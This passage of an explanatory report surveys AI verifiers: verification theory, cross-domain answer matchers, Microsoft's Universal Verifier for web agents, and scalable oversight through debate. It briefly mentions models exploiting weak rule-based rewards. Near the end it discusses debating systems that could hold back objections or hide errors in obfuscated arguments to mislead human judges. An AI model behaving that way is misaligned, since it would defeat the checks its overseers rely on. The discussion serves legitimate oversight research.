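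Avestimehr and colleagues also derive how many candidates are needed to find *D* different discoveries. They assume that some discoveries are much easier to reach than others, with the chance of generating the *j*-th easiest proportional to 1/*j*^α, where α is above 1. The number of candidates needed is then proportional to *D*^α. If α is 1.5, ten times as many discoveries require about 32 times as many candidates. The number of checks grows at the same rate if every candidate needs one, although a program that recognises repeats could avoid some of them. The result depends on the assumed pattern, and α may be hard to estimate for discoveries nobody has made yet.

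### The price of a solution in yes-or-no checks

A verifier that only accepts or rejects complete answers gives very little information when it rejects one. Yueksel (2026) calculates in *Verification with Transfer* that if an answer consists of *k* bits and all combinations are equally likely, a solver needs up to 2^*k* − 1 checks to be sure of finding it. The last combination needs no check because it must be right if all the others are wrong. The maximum is therefore 1,023 checks for 10 bits and more than a million for 20.

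Solving easier, related problems first can reduce this number. Each well-chosen bit of information about the answer halves the number of checks needed, so ten such bits reduce the million checks to 1,023. A related problem with a yes-or-no result provides at most one bit. If there is only one correct answer and the solver can choose ideal related problems, it needs on average at most about 3.3 more of them than the theoretical minimum.

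The order of related problems and checks can also matter. If the verifier makes no errors and the set of related problems is fixed, a solver with strict limits on both problems and checks loses nothing by doing all the related problems before its first check. If the verifier makes mistakes, the solver can do much better by alternating between the two, because a doubtful verdict can show which related problem to try next. Yueksel checked nearly all of these results in Lean.

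Real solvers rarely start with all answers equally likely. A good model puts most of its probability on a few candidates. A test suite that reports which test failed also gives more information than a bare rejection. But a model may fail to use the information it gets. In Yueksel's experiments, a small network similar to a language model used all the bits it received when the hidden problem had 5 dimensions and none when it had 11.

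## Whether one verifier could serve every domain

Most of the verifiers described so far work in one field. Someone had to write the tests, translate the theorem or label the proofs, and would have to start again in the next field. A universal verifier, which would judge outputs reliably across many or all fields, would require this setup work only once. Developers could also use reinforcement learning for work such as legal advice, where no program can supply the reward today.

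People use the name for three different things:

- **A universal matcher** compares an answer with a reference answer in any subject.
- **A universal correctness checker** decides whether an answer is right without a reference.
- **A universal quality judge** evaluates any work, including an essay or business plan on whose merits experts disagree.

A working matcher is little evidence that the other two are possible, because the reference answer does most of its work.

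### Matching answers in any subject

Matching rules reject many correct answers outside mathematics, so Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *General-Reasoner*, trained a small language model to do the matching instead. In one example, the question was how much work it takes to push a box one metre. The reference answer was 4.9 J, and a model answered 4.9 N·m, which is the same amount. The rule-based checker rejected this answer, and the trained model accepted it.

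The questions came from about five million entries on educational websites and forums. Ma and colleagues went back to the original pages, kept questions with a clear human-written answer, and had one of Google's Gemini models pick out those with short, checkable answers. That left about a million. Another Gemini model attempted each question eight times, and the team dropped those it always got right or always got wrong. Many of the latter were probably garbled. About 230,000 questions remained, in fields such as physics, finance and the humanities.

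The verifier therefore covers many subjects, but only types of question that suit it. The team kept fewer than 5% of the original entries, although it removed many for other reasons, such as being too easy.

The verifier has 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on Gemini's verdicts. It reads the question, the reference answer and the model's final answer, reasons briefly and outputs "true" or "false". Of 50,000 answers that Gemini had accepted, the verifier accepted 78.7% and a rule-based checker accepted 22.2%. The comparison doesn't show how often the verifier accepts wrong answers, because it included none that Gemini had rejected.

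The language model recognised more than three times as many correct answers as the rules did, but using it as the verifier improved training only slightly. Ma and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 120 steps with each verifier. It scored 60.1% on the MMLU-Pro benchmark with the language model as verifier and 58.1% with the rules. The other gains were between 0.4 and 1.5 points. This fits the earlier finding that wrongly rejecting answers does less harm than wrongly accepting them in ways a model can exploit.

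The variety of training questions seems to have mattered at least as much. A 14-billion-parameter model scored 39.5% on a benchmark covering 285 graduate disciplines after training on all subjects, and 35.6% after training only on mathematics. It also scored higher in mathematics after training on all subjects (53.9% compared with 48.6%), although a smaller model scored slightly lower. The gains varied by subject. In the full training run, the 4-billion-parameter model improved from 33.1% to 48.9% in philosophy but only from 26.0% to 29.2% in law.

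*Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used 638,000 college-level exam questions from at least 48 subjects, including medicine, law and civil engineering. The researchers removed the options from what had been multiple-choice questions, so the model had to write its own answers. A 72-billion-parameter model judged 160,000 attempts by comparing them with the experts' reference answers, and the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter verifier to reproduce its judgments. The verifier reads only the last line of each attempt.

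The table shows how many of the test questions a model answered correctly after training with each kind of reward. It had answered 15.0% correctly before training.

| Training questions | Rule-based reward | Reward from the small verifier |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 26.2% | 30.8% |
| 60,000 | 20.1% | 33.3% |
| 100,000 | 16.9% | 35.0% |

With rule-based verification, more training data made the model worse. One likely reason is that the rule checked only whether the response contained the reference text, so it rewarded wording as much as correctness.

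The 72-billion-parameter model that supplied the verifier's training labels also graded the test, so some of the improvement may come from learning what that model accepts. This is less of a concern because the model's verdicts agreed closely with GPT-4o's (κ above 0.86). In the version of the paper published in 2026, Su and colleagues add that strong models also agree closely with human graders when given a reference answer.

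These two studies are good evidence that one model can match fairly short answers to reference answers in dozens of subjects. The remaining expense is the reference answers, which Su and colleagues took from existing exams. Commissioning 638,000 of them at the illustrative $60 each used earlier would cost about $38 million.

### What OpenAI disclosed about its olympiad model

Much of the talk about a universal correctness checker began in July 2025, when OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. The model wrote its proofs in ordinary language, so outsiders wondered what had supplied the reward in training.

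Three of the researchers discussed the result in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*. Alex Wei said the early sign that excited the team was progress on "hard-to-verify tasks". Noam Brown described the techniques as general-purpose and said that OpenAI had used them in other systems or planned to. Nobody in the interview mentioned a universal verifier or explained how OpenAI rewarded the model's proofs. OpenAI hired former olympiad medallists to confirm the final proofs. Three of them graded each proof, and they agreed on every one.

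The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* adds that, according to OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek, the same reinforcement learning system helped train ChatGPT Agent and a model that came second in a programming contest. But a shared training system doesn't imply a shared verifier, because a contest program can be rewarded based on what happens when it runs, while a proof has to be checked some other way.

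The idea of a universal verifier came from outside these statements. *Bluesky Thread* (2025) reproduces one commentator's guesses about the result, including that OpenAI had a general-purpose verifier, probably a language model acting as a judge, and believed it was extremely hard to hack. Journalists later reported that OpenAI had a "universal verifier" in which one model checks and grades another's answers, using various sources to research them. *How Confident Are You, ChatGPT?* treats the idea as speculation and points out that such a verifier would be imperfect, like the model it judges.

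Sceptics replied that the reported method sounded like an ordinary language-model judge with more computation and better tools. They also objected that proofs are a poor example of work that is hard to verify. A proof takes an expert a long time to check, but experts usually agree on the result. A training method could depend on that agreement and fail on work where experts agree less, such as a business plan.

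The olympiad result can't settle whether one verifier could serve every domain. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems happened to be no harder than ones AI could already solve. On the sixth, the model used a lot of computation and ended with a statement that it had no answer. Training with a good verifier could produce this behaviour, because convincing but wrong proofs would receive no reward. Other training methods that reward reports of failure could also produce it.

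OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a technical description of the verifier since. The best-documented verifier of this kind is DeepSeekMath-V2, which needed expert labels to get started and checks only mathematical proofs.

### How Microsoft's Universal Verifier works

In April 2026, Microsoft researchers published a system called the Universal Verifier, which judges agents that use a web browser. Rosset and colleagues designed it to work without reference answers, in five main steps:

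1. A language model writes a rubric from the task alone. It hasn't seen the agent's run yet, so it can't fit the criteria to what the agent did.
2. It scores every screenshot for its relevance to every criterion and keeps the most relevant few for each. A run with 50 screenshots and six criteria needs 300 of these scores.
3. It awards points twice, first from the record of the agent's actions and then with the screenshots, which override the agent's own claims.
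4. A separate pass looks for side effects that the user didn't ask for, such as an extra item in the shopping cart.
5. The system reports the two results mentioned earlier, a process score for the agent's work and a yes-or-no outcome.

Rosset and colleagues attribute about half of the improvement in agreement with people to better rubrics. Early rubrics included requirements the user had never stated, or deducted points under several criteria for the same mistake.

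Some criteria also apply only sometimes. Suppose a user asks for organic blueberries, or ordinary ones if the shop has none, and the rubric gives four points for each kind and two for the right delivery address. If organic blueberries are sold out and the agent correctly buys ordinary ones, it earns six of ten points. The Universal Verifier removes the organic criterion because it doesn't apply, so the agent earns six of six.

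### How well it agrees with people

The table compares its outcome verdicts with human labels and with two older verifiers. In each cell, the first figure is for 140 runs labelled at Microsoft and the second for 106 runs labelled by outside annotators.

| Verifier | Agreement with people (κ) | Failures accepted | Successes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | 0.31 / 0.13 | 45% / 60% | 24% / 12% |
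| WebJudge | 0.44 / 0.26 | 22% / 40% | 33% / 12% |
| Universal Verifier | 0.64 / 0.58 | 1% / 8% | 32% / 31% |

During development, κ peaked at about 0.7 on Microsoft's own runs, but the team also used those runs to tune the system, so the outside labels are the better guide. The outside annotators agreed with each other at a κ of 0.53 to 0.57, about as closely as the verifier agreed with them.

The tradeoff for the low false positive rates is that the verifier rejects almost a third of successful runs. Even a false positive rate of 8% can be too high if most runs fail. Judging by the published figures, only about 16 of the 106 outside runs succeeded, and the verifier accepted roughly 18 runs, including 11 of the successes. Nearly 40% of the runs it accepted were therefore failures, according to the annotators.

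Some of those annotators may have been wrong. When the annotators saw the verifier's reasoning, they changed 16.6% of their outcome verdicts, nearly all from success to failure, and κ rose from 0.39 to 0.63. They may have recognised failures they had missed, or deferred to a confident explanation. The 0.39 is a reason to be cautious about the 0.58 in the table.

A newer language model explains only part of the Universal Verifier's advantage. When Rosset and colleagues ran WebVoyager with the same model as the Universal Verifier, its false positive rate on Microsoft's runs fell from 45% to 10%, but the share of successes it rejected rose from 24% to 44%. Its κ rose only to 0.43.

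The choice of verifier can change a benchmark's results considerably. On the WebVoyager benchmark, Fara-7B, a small Microsoft agent, had a success rate of 74.6% according to the benchmark's own verifier and 37.9% according to the Universal Verifier. The true rate may well lie in between, because WebVoyager's verifier accepts too much and the Universal Verifier rejects too much.

### One verifier, or a quick way to build many

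All these tests used web tasks, so the name is much broader than the evidence supports. The system reads screenshots and looks for problems typical of websites, such as login pages and sold-out products. It would probably need substantial changes to find a gap in a proof or a wrong dose in a treatment plan.

The way the verifier was built may transfer more easily. A human expert spent three weeks running 32 experiments and produced about 3,000 lines of code and 2,000 lines of prompts. Rosset and colleagues then deleted the prompts and had a coding agent, Claude Code, write new ones. The agent could keep a change only if it didn't raise the false positive rate, and a second agent checked that the first wasn't copying test examples into the prompts. In about a day, or 5% of the expert's time, the first agent reached roughly 70% of the expert's quality.

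Even with the expert's code and design principles, the agent mostly made small, cautious edits and missed the structural changes that had helped the expert most. But when it started from the expert's finished prompts, it improved on them.

Developers may not need a universal verifier if an agent can build a separate one for each field, with an expert setting the principles and labeling some examples. So far, the evidence that this works comes from one system in one field. At an illustrative $60 per label, a set of 140 labels would cost $8,400. The total cost would depend mainly on how many fields need their own verifier and how often new models make the old labels out of date.

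### Work with no agreed standard

The first condition in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* is that everyone agrees on what a good solution is. Without that agreement, a quality judge has no well-defined error rate. If 60 of 100 editors prefer one version of an essay and 40 prefer another, a judge that picks the first version disagrees with 40 editors who have made no mistake.

Developers can deal with this by choosing a standard in advance. Rosset and colleagues had to decide how to judge an agent that books a table through OpenTable when the user asked for the website Resy. They assumed that most users mainly want the table, so they count the booking as a success unless the user has indicated otherwise. This rule is sensible, but it would be wrong for someone who has a Resy voucher.

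A verifier that judged every kind of work would need thousands of such decisions, and many would involve values as well as convenience. For example, whether a news summary is balanced or a eulogy is too frank depends on values that differ between readers. A model can learn to predict what a particular group would approve of, which may be useful, but the developer has to choose the group. *General-Reasoner* and *Crossing the Reward Bridge* avoid this problem by using only questions with reference answers, so their results are not evidence that a universal quality judge is possible.

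### Three objections in principle

Some objections to a single verifier would apply however good the models became. One comes from Rice's theorem, which concerns properties of a program's behaviour, such as always returning the right answer. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it has the property.

A perfect verifier of leap-year functions is impossible, because it could be used to determine whether any program stops, and no method can do that. For any program *P*, we can write a function that runs *P*, ignores its result, and then returns the correct answer for the year. This function is correct if *P* stops and never returns anything if *P* runs forever, so verifying the function would also determine whether *P* stops.

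The theorem rules out a verifier that always returns an answer and is never wrong. A useful verifier can still return "unknown", reject any program that takes more than a second or, like Dafny and Lean, reject anything without an acceptable proof. The theorem also doesn't apply to verifiers that make occasional mistakes, as all language-model judges do.

Missing information is a more practical obstacle. If two users send the same request and receive the same output but want different things, a verifier given only the request and the output must return the same verdict for both, and it will be wrong for one of them. If 70% of users want one thing and 30% want another, no such verifier can be right for more than 70% of them, however capable it is.

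A verifier can overcome this if it has more information, for example from reading the user's earlier messages or asking her a question. The shop owner's agent could ask whether a customer may place two identical orders within an hour. But the user then has to answer, so she takes back part of the work of checking.

Evidence is similarly scarce in robotics. A model that watches video can check almost any household task, but a camera can't show whether a screw is tight. A torque sensor gives much more credible evidence about the screw, but it can't detect whether towels are folded. A universal verifier would have to rely on checks that are available for every task, which for many tasks are not the most credible.

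The third objection is that judges miss more errors as generators improve, as in the earlier experiments on judging. Developers can reply that judges improve too, and that DeepSeek trained its verifier further as the proofs got better. Such training works as long as a person or a trusted procedure can still supply correct labels for the hardest outputs.

In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, says he expects better graders to help for the next few generations of models. He thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human.

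### Overseeing work that nobody can check directly

Once people can no longer judge an output themselves, they need a way to use AI systems' help without simply trusting those systems. Researchers call this scalable oversight. Geoffrey Irving and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated it at a conference in August 2026 (gustaf, *Transcript*, 2026). Irving is chief scientist at Resolution and previously worked at several AI laboratories and the UK's AI Security Institute. Yudkowsky has warned about the dangers of superintelligence for more than two decades.

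Yudkowsky and Irving began by stating beliefs that the other might reject and raising or lowering a hand to show how strongly they disagreed. Yudkowsky expects that current human institutions, or anything close to them, could not align a superintelligence, meaning make it reliably pursue what people intend. Irving signalled strong disagreement.

Irving has worked for years on a method also called debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person decides which one has won. The person doesn't need to understand the whole argument, because each round narrows the dispute. If one system makes a 1,000-step argument that contains an error, its opponent can narrow the error down to 100 steps, then 10, then one, so after three rounds the person has only one step to check.

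If this method worked for every kind of argument, it would come close to a universal correctness checker. The AI systems would do the searching, and the person would need to judge only small claims. The method also gives the systems a reason to be honest, since a system that makes a false claim loses whenever its opponent can expose it.

Hilton, Marie_DB and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what else the method needs. Irving is one of the co-authors. They argue that debate could provide a training reward that favours what developers actually want, given three further things:

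- **Exploration guarantees.** Developers need assurance that training has led the systems to try the strategies that matter, for example that neither system is holding back its best objections.
- **A solution to obfuscated arguments.** A system may produce a long argument that is wrong somewhere, although neither system can find where.
- **Good human input.** The people who judge the small claims have to judge them correctly.

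Obfuscated arguments are the hardest of these to dismiss, because they remove the advantage of having an opponent. If nobody knows which of the 1,000 steps is wrong, a person who checks one at random has a 0.1% chance of finding the error. An honest opponent can say that it doubts the conclusion, but a dishonest opponent could say the same about a correct conclusion.

The two men differ partly on what would count as success. Yudkowsky's claim is about institutions, so a method that works in theory wouldn't refute it. A company would also have to meet all three conditions for its most capable model, while competitors may be moving faster. Irving's approach has the advantage that researchers can test parts of it now. They can plant an error in a long argument, have two systems debate it, and measure how often the judge ends up at the step containing the error. These tests provide less evidence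 about the errors that matter most for a superintelligence, because researchers can plant only errors they understand.
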